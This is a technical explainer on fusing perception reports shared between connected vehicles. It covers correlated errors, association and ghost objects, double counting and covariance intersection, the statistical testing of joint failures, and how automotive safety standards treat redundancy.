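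| Error correlation among the copies | Factor when all three agree | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

The factor falls below 9 at a correlation of about 0.4. Above that, the ego vehicle should follow the fourth car even when all three copies disagree with it. If the ego vehicle instead weights the votes as if they were independent, it follows the copies whenever they all agree and the fourth car otherwise. At a correlation of 0.5, it is then right 88.6% of the time, less than the 90% that the fourth car achieves alone. At a correlation of 0.25, it is right 92.0% of the time, so the copies still help.

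Pairwise correlation doesn't fully determine the right weights. If the correlation of 0.25 comes from a shared blind spot rather than a shared signal, the copies' agreement is worth a factor of 9.3 instead of 14, because all three are wrong together more often.

The general rule is to compare how often the whole pattern of votes occurs with a pedestrian and without one. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* gives this as the optimal test and shows that it becomes a weighted sum when the decisions are independent given whether a pedestrian is present. Sensor network research took up the harder case of correlated decisions long ago. *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016) cites classical papers on their optimal fusion by Drakopoulos and Lee and by Kam, Zhu, Gray and a co-author.

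The number of patterns makes this difficult in practice, since ten different cars can vote in 1,024 ways and a tester would need the frequency of each with and without a pedestrian. Grouping the cars by stack reduces the number to a manageable level. If three cars with the same stack are equally reliable and equally well placed, only their number of yes votes matters, so there are four possible results. The tester measures how often each result occurs in occupied scenes and in empty ones. The ratio of those two frequencies is the factor for that result, so the tester doesn't need to model the correlation.

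The ego vehicle can then multiply the factors from different stacks if their errors are independent enough. Where two makers' stacks also fail together, such as in fog, the tester should measure separate factors for those conditions or treat the two stacks as one group. This requires the ego vehicle to know which cars run the same software, and ETSI's messages don't include this information. Until they do, a cautious builder can treat all cars with unknown software as if they ran the same stack. This discards some good evidence, but it prevents a large fleet from outvoting a better car just because it has more vehicles.

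## Matching reports and avoiding double counting

Before the ego vehicle can count two reports as two votes for one pedestrian, it must establish that both describe the same pedestrian. The object lists it receives are measured at slightly different moments and relative to different cars. Mohammadisarab and colleagues describe three steps for combining them. Alignment converts all the entries to one time and one coordinate system, association groups the entries that describe the same object, and fusion merges each group into a single object. The ego vehicle also needs to know where each report originated, because a car that only relays another car's detection adds no evidence.

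### Aligning time and position

If a report is 200 milliseconds old, an oncoming car driving at 14 metres a second has moved 2.8 metres since the measurement. The ego vehicle can correct for this by shifting the car's reported position along its reported velocity, which works well unless the car has braked or turned since. At the one-second delays of the Nanjing stress test, the correction would be 14 metres and much less reliable.

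Position is harder to correct, because a sender measures each object relative to itself. The ego vehicle has to add the sender's position, which usually comes from satellite positioning. Suppose we write each position as metres ahead of the ego vehicle, then metres to its left. A van has stopped at (40, 0), and the ego vehicle's sensors place it there correctly. An oncoming car at (60, 3.5) reports that the van is 20 metres ahead of it and 3.5 metres to its left. Since the two cars face each other, the ego vehicle subtracts both distances from the oncoming car's position and gets (60 − 20, 3.5 − 3.5) = (40, 0), which matches its own measurement.

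Suppose the oncoming car's satellite receiver is off by 3 metres along the road and 2 metres across it, so the car gives its own position as (63, 5.5). It has measured the van accurately, but the same subtraction now gives (43, 2), which is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 metres from the van. If the ego vehicle merges only reports that lie within 3 metres of each other, it lists two vans, the second straddling the line between the two lanes. This second van is a ghost object, a nonexistent object that appears when the ego vehicle fails to match reports of one real object.

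A heading error causes a larger position error the further the object is from the sender. An error of one degree shifts the reported position of an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres.

A position error, by contrast, shifts all of a sender's objects by the same amount, so the ego vehicle can sometimes remove it. Suppose the oncoming car is in view, and the ego vehicle's sensors place it at (60, 3.5), but the position in its message is (63, 5.5). Subtracting the difference, (3, 2), from every position in the message moves the van back to (40, 0). If the sender is out of sight, the ego vehicle would need another object that both cars can see.

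### Deciding which reports belong together

Association usually starts from the distance between each pair of reports. Mohammadisarab and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which joins the closest pair first, then the next closest, and never puts two reports from the same source into one group. The Hungarian algorithm instead looks for the best overall pairing, such as the one with the smallest total distance.

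The choice of algorithm can change how many pedestrians the ego vehicle counts at a crossing. Suppose two pedestrians stand at 0 and 2 metres along it. The ego vehicle places both correctly, another car reports them at 1.5 and 3.5 metres, and reports can match only if they are within 2 metres of each other. The greedy algorithm first joins the closest pair, which is the ego vehicle's pedestrian at 2 and the other car's at 1.5. The remaining reports, at 0 and 3.5, are too far apart to match, so the ego vehicle counts three pedestrians. Minimising the total distance instead joins 0 with 1.5 and 2 with 3.5, which gives the correct count of two.

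The distance limit for matching reports should depend on the class of the object and on how uncertain the positions are. A limit of 5 metres would have joined the two reports of the van, but it could also merge reports of two pedestrians who walk a metre apart.

Matching errors carry over into the vote. Suppose three cars all detect the same pedestrian:

| Reports that the ego vehicle matches | One-of-three rule | Majority rule |
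|---|---|---|
| All three | one pedestrian | one pedestrian |
| Two, with the third left over | two pedestrians | one pedestrian |
| None | three pedestrians | no pedestrian |

Under the majority rule, a group of cars can overlook a pedestrian they have all detected if they fail to match their reports. Merging reports of different objects causes the opposite error. If one car reports a pedestrian and another mistakes a reflection two metres away for one, the ego vehicle may count two votes for a pedestrian somewhere in between.

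### Ghost vehicles on a simulated highway

In a 2026 study at the Universidad Miguel Hernández in Elche, Spain, Mohammadisarab and colleagues tested association and fusion on a simulated highway, assuming perfect alignment in time. The road was 5 kilometres long, with two lanes in each direction and 60 vehicles per kilometre. Half the vehicles were connected, and ten times a second each of these broadcast all the objects it detected. Every vehicle had five sensors with a range of 200 metres, which detected any vehicle within that range that wasn't hidden behind another. The team ran more than 1,000 ten-second simulations.

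A vehicle counted as correctly located if the ego vehicle's final list placed it within 5 metres of its true position. The table gives the share of vehicles up to 50 metres away that met this test. The figures with sharing assume no lost messages and no satellite error.

| | Ego vehicle alone | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| No sensing noise | 71% | about 98% |
| High sensing noise | 50% | about 75% |

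Without noise, the ego vehicle misses 29% of nearby vehicles because others block its view, and sharing recovers nearly all of them. The last 2% are vehicles that no connected vehicle could see. Low sensing noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the distance, makes almost no difference. High noise has a standard deviation in position of about 5% of the distance, or 2 metres at 40 metres and 5 metres at 100 metres. Some vehicles then fall outside the 5-metre limit, and the association step groups others wrongly.

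Lost messages did little harm at short and medium distances. On average, 3.4 connected vehicles detected the same vehicle, and the ego vehicle still received 2.8 reports of it. Satellite positioning errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres lowered the share of correctly located vehicles by only about 3%.

Satellite errors had a clearer effect on the number of ghosts. With low sensing noise, they added about one object to the number in the ideal case for each 50-metre range of distance from the ego vehicle. With high sensing noise, the list had about four too many per range. Both figures are averages over all the ranges, which extend to 500 metres when vehicles share data, so the totals are about ten and about 40 extra objects.

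The range covers 50 metres of road on either side of the ego vehicle, so at this density it holds about six real vehicles. With high noise, the ego vehicle lists about ten. The difference understates the number of false entries, because each real vehicle that the ego vehicle fails to locate offsets one false entry in the count. If it correctly locates three quarters of the six, five or six of the ten entries are duplicates or badly misplaced.

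*Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with researchers from Toyota, helps to explain the ghosts. It varied the share of connected vehicles from none to all. Even with low sensing noise and satellite positioning errors of only half a metre, ghosts appeared, particularly close to the ego vehicle, though none appeared beyond the range of its own sensors. The cause was the rule that two reports from one source can't describe the same object. Once one of a sender's reports has joined a group with the ego vehicle's detection, another report from that sender can't join the group, however close it is. If that report matches no other group, it remains as a ghost.

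Raising the satellite error to 2 metres produced many more ghosts but reduced the share of correctly located vehicles by only about 2%. A tester who counted only the real vehicles the group found would therefore hardly notice the error.

The position error of correctly located vehicles also grew as more vehicles shared data. Mohammadisarab and colleagues attribute this to noise in the received reports. Part of the rise may also come from averaging over more vehicles that are hidden from the ego vehicle and measured only by others. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare the same vehicles with and without sharing.

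Both studies draw sensing errors from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Neither models errors that several vehicles share, such as when three cars see only the near side of a lorry and all place its centre two metres too close. The simulated sensors also never miss vehicles in plain view or report reflections as vehicles. The gains in these simulations therefore come from coverage, and the results do not measure how well one vehicle's report corrects another's missed detection.

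### How one report becomes several

Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is on the crossing start even, and one car's report raises them to 9 to 1. Three such reports raise them to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 if the cars' errors are independent. If the second and third cars only relay what the first one sent, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

A relayed report can also return to the car that sent it:

1. Car A mistakes a reflection for a pedestrian, puts the odds at 9 to 1 and broadcasts this.
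2. Car B can't see the spot. It copies the pedestrian into its own object list at 9 to 1 and broadcasts the list.
3. Car A treats B's message as confirmation, multiplies the odds to 81 to 1 and broadcasts again.
4. Car B multiplies its 9 by A's 81, gets 729 to 1 and broadcasts that.
5. Car A multiplies 81 by 729 and is now at about 59,000 to 1.

At ten messages a second, this takes less than half a second, and no sensor has measured anything new since the first step. The false pedestrian may even stay on both vehicles' lists after A's sensors stop detecting the reflection, because A and B keep reporting it to each other.

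*Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls double counting "rumor propagation". *State Estimation* (2026) describes the same circular reasoning in connected robots that take turns sending each other their position estimates and merge them as if they were independent.

A car could relay another car's report as its own observation without anyone intending it to. ETSI's specification allows a car to store received perception messages in the same database as its own sensor data, and to draw on that database for its outgoing messages. A car built this way needs to keep the two kinds of data apart. Repeated messages can also cause double counting. If a car reports the same reflection ten times in a second, the ego vehicle should count those ten messages as one vote.

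Double counting also distorts position estimates. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulates a car and a truck that both track a van approaching a junction. The car and truck repeatedly exchange and merge their estimates. If they ignore the information the estimates already share, the car's estimate of the van's path overshoots when the van turns left.

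The overshoot occurs because a tracking filter weights each new measurement by how uncertain its current estimate is. If the estimate and the measurement are equally uncertain, each gets half the weight. If double counting has cut the estimate's stated variance to a fifth of its true value, the new measurement gets only a sixth of the weight, so the filter responds too slowly to the turn.

### Covariance intersection

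Julier and Uhlmann's covariance intersection merges position estimates when nobody knows how strongly their errors are correlated. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it calculates

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

Here x is the merged position, P is its variance, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to minimize P. For positions in two or three dimensions, the variances become covariance matrices and 1/P becomes the inverse matrix. Naive fusion, which treats the errors as independent, uses the same formulas without the weights ω and 1 − ω.

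*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Naive fusion adds their inverse variances, 1 + 1, which gives a fused variance of 1/2. This is too small if the second estimate is a copy of the first, because the copy adds no information. Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 halves each inverse variance before adding them, 0.5 + 0.5, so the variance stays at 1.

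The method avoids double counting because its weights add up to 1. We can think of 1/P as the amount of information in an estimate. Information that both estimates contain enters the sum once with weight ω and once with weight 1 − ω, so it counts once in total, whereas naive fusion counts it twice.

The true variance depends on how strongly the two position errors are correlated. This correlation concerns errors in metres, so it is not the ρ of yes-or-no judgements. For two estimates with a variance of 1 each, merged with equal weights, the figures are:

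| Correlation of position errors | True variance | Naive fusion reports | Covariance intersection reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Forsling and colleagues prove that covariance intersection never gives too small a variance, however the errors in the two original estimates are correlated, provided that the variance stated for each of those estimates is not too small. A sending vehicle breaks this condition if it reports its sensors' noise but leaves out the error in its own satellite-derived position.

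*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends checking for such problems while the system runs. The tracking filter predicts each new measurement and how large the squared prediction error should be on average. If the actual squared errors are persistently larger, the builder has overlooked a correlation, a timing error or some of the noise. An ego vehicle can run this check on the road because the check doesn't require the object's true position.

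Covariance intersection also can't correct matching errors, because it combines only reports that the association step has already grouped. Mohammadisarab and colleagues used it in both highway studies and still got ghosts.

### What the caution costs

If the errors are independent, covariance intersection wastes some of the information. In Graf's example, it gives twice the true variance. With five independent cars, each with an error variance of 1, the true variance of their average would be 0.2, but covariance intersection would still give 1. If the errors are measured in metres, the planner would allow for a standard deviation of 1 metre instead of the true 0.45, and might slow down or swerve for a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement.

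With equal weights, covariance intersection gives the same merged position as naive fusion and changes only the stated uncertainty. But when one estimate is clearly better than the other, it can discard real information. Forsling and colleagues point out that for two one-dimensional estimates with variances of 1 and 4, the best value of ω, the first estimate's weight, is 1, so the method keeps only that estimate. If the errors were independent, merging both would have reduced the variance to 0.8.

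Covariance intersection helps more when the cars are uncertain in different directions. Suppose a camera car on the main road estimates a pedestrian's position with a variance of 1 across the road and 9 along it, and a camera car on a side street has the reverse. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. That is twice the 0.9 that independent errors would allow, but the total over both directions falls from 10 for either car alone to 3.6.

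Forsling and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee a smaller variance if the correlation is completely unknown. A builder who knows something about the correlation can do better. The split form of the method, which *State Estimation* covers, divides each variance into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared, and applies the cautious weights only to the shared part. If two reports each have a variance of 1, half independent and half possibly shared, the merged variance is 0.75. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck find that the original method can discard too much information, and they offer another less conservative method in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*.

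### Source labels for votes

Covariance intersection prevents double counting in position estimates, but not in votes on whether an object exists or which class it belongs to. Suppose two cars relay a third car's report of a cyclist. The method merges the three positions without lowering the estimated error, but a separate vote on the class still counts the one report as three votes for "cyclist".

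The ego vehicle could apply similar caution to the odds by taking the geometric mean of all the reports, which amounts to giving them weights that add up to 1. Three copies of a 9 to 1 report would then stay at 9 to 1, but so would three independent reports, which would otherwise reach 729 to 1. Agreement between cars would therefore never strengthen the evidence. If the cars are meant to provide second opinions, a builder should find out which reports are copies.

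The simplest safeguard is for each car to broadcast only what its own sensors have detected, and to calculate each confidence without using anything it has received. It may still use other cars' reports for its own driving, but it must keep separate object lists for driving and sending. Copying a received object into the outgoing list would be easy to prevent. It is harder to notice when a received report has influenced the car's own judgement, for instance by lowering the detection threshold at that spot. The outgoing judgement then partly repeats the received one, even though the car's own sensors did detect something.

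A strict ban on relaying would reduce coverage somewhat, because a relayed message can reach a car outside the original sender's radio range. A builder who wants to allow relaying can require a source label on every object that gives the original sender, that sender's number for the object and the time of measurement. The ego vehicle then accepts the object from any relay but counts only one vote per original sender. If a relay has merged several cars' reports, the label has to list all of them.

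ETSI's object numbers last only until the sender changes its pseudonym, the temporary identity that protects the driver's privacy. If the ego vehicle still holds a report under the old pseudonym when a report under the new one arrives, it may count one sender as two. It can reduce this risk by letting old reports expire quickly and by checking whether two apparent senders occupy the same place.

For position estimates, labels can't fully separate shared from independent information. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call keeping track of common information cumbersome or even impossible in general. One reason is that position errors can become correlated even when the cars exchange no messages. If two cars both expect a van to drive straight on and it turns, both will predict it too far down the road. Once a tracking filter has mixed such errors with information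 from earlier messages, the ego vehicle can't simply subtract the shared part. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests that senders share, where possible, only the difference between each new measurement and the prediction, because these differences are closer to independent than complete estimates. Covariance intersection can handle the dependence that remains.

Vehicles may also receive fewer separate reports of each object. According to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, an early 2026 draft revision of ETSI's message standard emphasizes the value of information, which can lead senders to omit objects that other cars have already reported.

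## Testing for joint failures and deciding whether to rely on the group

If senders leave out objects that other cars have already reported, a tester can't use radio messages to count joint errors, because a deliberate omission looks the same as a missed detection. The tester needs each car's internal record of what it judged before it received any messages.

### Recording the judgements and the truth

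For the crossing, an encounter is one approach by two or more cars that all have a clear view of it. In each encounter, the test team works in four steps:

1. It logs each car's own judgement at the time limit, before the car uses any received report, along with the car's sensors and software release.
2. It establishes what was on the crossing without using any of the cars' judgements.
3. It counts how often each car erred and how often they erred together.
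4. It repeats the count for each kind of scene and each kind of error.

On a test track, the team can use the dummy's known position as the reference. On a public road, it can combine a high-resolution lidar with human annotators who don't see the cars' output. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* uses high-resolution lidar and human labelling as its reference for five sensors that view the same area. The annotators should also match detections to pedestrians, because if the ego vehicle's matching software does this, the ghost objects it creates will appear in the table as perception errors.

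For misclassifications, the log has to include the class each car chose, because ρ is the same whether the cars choose the same wrong class or different ones. If one car classifies a pedestrian as a cyclist and another as a signpost, both are wrong, but the ego vehicle can at least detect that they disagree. If both choose "signpost", it can't detect the error from their reports.

### Two hundred errors each, fifty together

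Suppose cars A and B complete 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Each misses 200 pedestrians, and 50 of these are the same.

| | Car B right | Car B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A right** | 9,650 | 150 |
| **Car A wrong** | 150 | 50 |

If the errors were independent, both cars would miss the same pedestrian in only 10,000 × 2% × 2% = 4 encounters. With N encounters, J joint errors, and E₁ and E₂ errors by the two cars, the correlation is

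ρ = (N × J − E₁ × E₂) / √[E₁(N − E₁) × E₂(N − E₂)]

This gives 460,000 / 1,960,000, or about 0.23. If A is the ego vehicle, B detects 150 of the 200 pedestrians that A misses, or 75%. If the errors were independent, B would detect 98% of them.

The count of 50 joint errors is partly due to chance. If we treat A's 200 misses as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for B's failure rate among them runs from 19% to 32%, which puts ρ between about 0.18 and 0.30. So 10,000 encounters are enough to show that the two cars don't err independently and that B detects at least two thirds of the pedestrians A misses.

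Poor labels could hide most of the shared misses. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that hand labelling takes 5 to 90 minutes per image, so the team may prefer to use a large neural network. Suppose that network misses 40 of the 50 pedestrians that both cars missed. Those 40 encounters would then appear in the table as empty crossings that both cars judged correctly. Each car would be left with 160 misses, only ten of them shared, and ρ would appear to be 0.05.

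### Splitting the table by scene

The overall figure of 0.23 may describe none of the conditions in which the cars actually drive. Here are the same 10,000 encounters divided by light and weather:

| | Encounters | Missed by each car | Missed by both | Expected if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 8,000 | 80 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Rain at night | 1,500 | 60 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
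| Low sun | 500 | 60 | 40 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **200** | **50** | **4** | **0.23** |

Only 5% of the encounters happen in low sun, but they account for 80% of the joint misses. In clear daylight, B detects 78 of the 80 pedestrians that A misses, and the two joint misses could easily be due to chance. In low sun, B detects only 20 of the 60 that A misses. A builder could reasonably rely on this pair in clear daylight, but not in low sun.

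Dividing the test data into smaller groups makes each group's figures less certain, and a tester who creates dozens of groups will find some alarming values by chance. It is better to choose the groups before the test from known causes of shared errors, such as glare, fog and common software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting list, which sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these.

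### How many encounters a claim needs

A test with no joint failures doesn't show that joint failures never happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent encounters is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/N

If two cars go 10,000 encounters without failing together, their joint failure rate might still be as high as 3 in 10,000. To claim fewer than one joint failure in a million encounters, the team needs about three million encounters without one. This takes about six months if 100 pairs of cars each drive eight hours a day and meet 20 suitable pedestrians an hour.

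The same rule limits how much the team can learn from checking the labels. Suppose the team re-examines 1,000 encounters that every car judged empty and finds no overlooked pedestrian. It could still be that 0.3% of such encounters contain one, or 30 in 10,000, which is close to the 50 joint misses in the example.

Counting each video frame as a trial greatly overstates the amount of data. A five-second encounter recorded at ten frames a second yields 50 frames of the same pedestrian in the same light. At that rate, three million frames come from only 60,000 encounters, which support a claim of one joint failure in 20,000, not one in a million. Separate encounters can also be related, as when 30 people cross the same road on the same evening under the same low sun. The tester should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole days or drives, not single encounters.

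ISO 21448, a safety standard discussed below, uses the same formula for test distances. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, review ways to shorten such tests and warn against simply extending a test that has failed. Suppose a team plans for three million encounters with no joint failure but sees one. If it had planned to allow one failure, it would have needed 4.7 million encounters. If it decides to continue to 4.7 million only after seeing the failure, a pair of cars with exactly the unacceptable rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Sequential tests, which allow a decision at any point, avoid this problem if the team sets the rules in advance.

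The choice of statistical method can also reduce the number of encounters a test requires without making the cars any safer. In a Bayesian test, the team starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the data. With a flat prior, the team again needs three million clean encounters, but only 1.9 million with Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify another.

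A better way to save effort is to collect more of the scenes that cause joint failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines a simulation of the car and its surroundings with a sensitivity analysis, which shows where the team needs more data. In the example, the team could run 5,000 extra encounters in low sun, then weight the results so that low sun again counts for 5%. It could also add faults to existing recordings, using software released by Possenti and colleagues with 94 kinds of artificial sensor fault, each at four levels of severity. Applying the same glare to both cars' recordings would show whether their stacks fail together without the need for new recordings, but only as far as the artificial glare resembles real glare.

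### Does redundancy reduce the testing?

Proving that a car's perception is safer than a human's takes far more data than any of these examples requires. Gottschalk and colleagues (2021) asked whether redundant perception channels could make such a proof feasible.

The calculation starts from German traffic in 2019, when one person died for about every 250 million kilometres driven. The most favourable case assumes one labelled image for every ten metres, a tenfold improvement on human safety, and half of the remaining risk allotted to perception errors. At 95% confidence, the test needs 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. The least favourable case needs about 15,000 times as many images.

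If a car has two independent channels, either of which is enough to detect a pedestrian, and the tolerable rate of fatal error is p per kilometre, each channel can have an error rate as high as √p. Under the favourable assumptions, p is one in five billion, so each channel may fail once in about 70,000 kilometres. The test then needs 52 million images, fewer by a factor of nearly 29,000.

That factor depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length, which Gottschalk and colleagues set at one kilometre. If each trial were ten metres, p would be a hundred times smaller and the saving ten times larger for the same car. Assuming independence over a kilometre is also different from assuming it over ten metres, which is another reason to define an encounter before the test.

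The saving also depends on the channels failing independently. When each channel rarely fails, the chance that both fail is roughly ρ, the correlation between their failures, times the chance that one does. If ρ is only 0.01, the saving falls from a factor of 29,000 to at most 100, and the number of test images required rises to about 37 billion once each channel has its own test set.

The tester would also have to prove that ρ is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the data needed for this as z²/p, where z² is between about 3 and 14, depending on the required confidence. That is roughly as much as the direct test needs, because the tester still has to check how rarely the channels fail together. If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 encounters, they fail together once in a million, and checking that rate takes millions of encounters.

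### Training networks to fail separately

The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured were far above 0.01, even between networks with separate training data or different views. They tried to lower these correlations by adding a penalty during training. It applied whenever one network gave a wrong answer, and it rose with the probability that another network gave to the same wrong answer. They tried different weights on this penalty with groups of five networks, which again read either identical images of letters (the EMNIST dataset) or digits seen from different angles (3D-MNIST).

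| Weight of the penalty | Average ρ | Average accuracy of one network | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 0 | 0.70 | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| Letters, 10 | 0.53 | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| Letters, 100 | 0.43 | 63% | 93% | 64% |
| Digits, 0 | 0.25 | 74% | 97% | 81% |
| Digits, 10 | 0.22 | 69% | 96% | 75% |
| Digits, 100 | 0.15 | 35% | 88% | 22% |

A moderate penalty slightly raised the chance that at least one network read the letter correctly. A strong penalty lowered the correlation further but ruined most of the networks. One likely reason is that a network can reduce the penalty by giving a different wrong answer as well as by giving the right one. With digits, where the different angles had already reduced the correlation, the penalty didn't help.

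Gottschalk and colleagues conclude from the lowest correlation in their experiments that redundancy could cut the test data needed by at most a factor of ten. With ρ at 0.15, the factor is about seven. They present this as a preliminary result from small networks and simple images, not as an estimate for cameras and lidars in traffic.

The result limits what a tester can prove from few encounters, but it doesn't limit how much a second vehicle helps. With a correlation of 0.23, car B detects three quarters of the pedestrians that car A misses, and 10,000 encounters are enough to support a claim that it detects at least two thirds. A builder can test within weeks whether the group removes most of the ego vehicle's misses, but showing that the group misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million takes millions of encounters, with or without redundancy.

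### What other work adds

The idea of testing redundant sensors separately is older than the 2021 study. Berk et al. (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, allowed for dependent errors and different environmental conditions. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this line of work describes voting sensors with k-of-n models. For dependent errors, it uses a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies at random, just as it does across scenes that differ in difficulty.

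Later work has tried to do without labels. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) addresses the difficulty of obtaining the truth about the surroundings in a field test. The general approach is to infer each sensor's reliability from how the sensors agree and disagree, so a fleet could collect evidence in normal driving. This can identify a sensor that often disagrees with the others, but finding a shared blind spot also requires some labelled data or an assumption about how the sensors' errors depend on each other, because the sensors agree when they all miss the same pedestrian.

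Betschinske and colleagues think the saving from redundancy can be calculated, but only with detailed knowledge of how the channels work inside. They also think a fully independent second channel is rarely affordable for a function as complex as emergency braking, and they conclude that no alternative can fully replace road tests. For a group of cars from different makers, getting that detailed knowledge would be a serious obstacle, since each maker would have to open its stack to the others or to a common tester.

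### What the safety standards ask

Three standards bear on shared failures, and they cover different parts of the problem.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities, which is the condition that ρ measures. Where a safety argument relies on two elements being independent, the standard requires an analysis of common causes, such as a shared power supply, and of failures that spread from one element to another. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262. They place effects of the environment under ISO 21448, since a camera blinded by low sun, for example, hasn't malfunctioned.

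ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a perception system failing to recognise a man carrying a board. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex lets a manufacturer set easier test targets for redundant channels if any one of them can keep the function safe on its own. The manufacturer must first show that the channels have no shared failure modes or account for the dependence between them in its statistics. Of the three standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring a table of joint errors.

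UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. If a manufacturer relies on redundancy, the argument must address common causes of failure. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark, and none of the three standards sets a maximum ρ.

Counting vehicles or sensors cannot replace this analysis. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) draws on work by Cassel and colleagues to argue that engineers should judge redundancy by the abilities and failure conditions it covers. By this measure, five cars with the same camera model facing the same sunset provide no more redundancy than one.

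All three standards also assume that someone is responsible for the whole system. But in a mixed group, the other cars' makers can change their software without telling the ego vehicle's maker. The most practical solution is for the ego vehicle's maker to show that the vehicle is safe on its own, and then to justify each way the vehicle uses the group.

### Warn, add or overrule

An error by the group does more harm the more control the group has over the ego vehicle:

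| What the group may do | Harm if the group is wrong | What tests must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a driver, or make the car more attentive | Needless warnings | Warnings are right often enough for drivers to heed them |
| Add an object that the ego vehicle hasn't detected | Needless braking | Few false alarms, including ghosts from failed matching |
| Overrule an object that the ego vehicle has detected | A collision | The other cars very rarely miss the same object, in this kind of scene and with their current software |

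A builder who knows nothing about the other cars' software should use their reports only as warnings, which can add objects but not remove them. This doesn't require a low ρ. If the cars share blind spots, the group adds few pedestrians, but the ego vehicle keeps everything it detected itself. The main risk is false braking. In the ISO 21448 example that Betschinske and colleagues describe, an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The standard lets the manufacturer raise this limit because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a collision, the limit can be 100 times higher.

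Overruling the ego vehicle's report is much riskier, and shared errors can change which decision is right. Suppose the ego vehicle reports a pedestrian, while cars A and B from the earlier table, both with a clear view, report nothing. Each of the three detects 98% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. One scene in 100 has a pedestrian. The ego vehicle's report alone brings the odds of a pedestrian to about 1 to 1.

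If A and B erred independently, they would both miss a pedestrian in 0.04% of cases. When neither reports a pedestrian, the odds that one is there would then fall to 1 in 2,475. In the test, however, they both missed 0.5% of pedestrians, so the odds fall only to 1 in 198. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the ego vehicle should drive on at odds of 1 in 2,475 but brake at 1 in 198. In low sun, where both missed 8%, the odds would still be about 1 in 12. These calculations all assume that the ego vehicle's errors are independent of theirs.

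A builder could probably justify overruling a pedestrian detection in very few situations. Overruling makes more sense for harmless corrections, such as removing a suspected plastic bag from the road when three different stacks with a close view detect nothing. Changing an object's class needs the same care, because changing "pedestrian" to "signpost" works like removing a pedestrian, and changing "signpost" to "pedestrian" works like adding one.

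### When the cars disagree

If another car reports a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle hasn't detected, the ego vehicle should first check whether it can see the spot. If a van blocks its view, the two cars' observations don't conflict, and the ego vehicle should slow down as if the pedestrian were there. If it has a clear view, it can start braking gently and look again. At 50 km/h, a car 40 metres from the crossing can stop with a deceleration of 2.4 m/s², which is gentle enough for passengers. If it waits one second for confirmation before braking, it needs 3.7 m/s². Early, gentle braking therefore gives the ego vehicle time to check with little disruption, and it can release the brakes if its own sensors keep showing an empty crossing and the other car withdraws its report.

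If the ego vehicle detects a pedestrian whom the others don't report, it should keep her on its list.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) applies a similar check within one car that has several perception channels. The check compares the path planned by one channel with the scene detected by another. In one test, one channel places a pedestrian at a safe distance from the road and the other places them dangerously close, so the check predicts a collision. A strict check can often stop a car unnecessarily. Adding a third channel clearly improved the car's ability to keep driving, even though that channel had its own limitations.

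### When radio contact fails

A driver-assistance system can often switch off acceptably when something fails, because a human is driving. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (2020) explains that safe operation is much harder when the system itself is driving. The group can stop sending judgements at any moment without causing danger only if the ego vehicle never depended on them.

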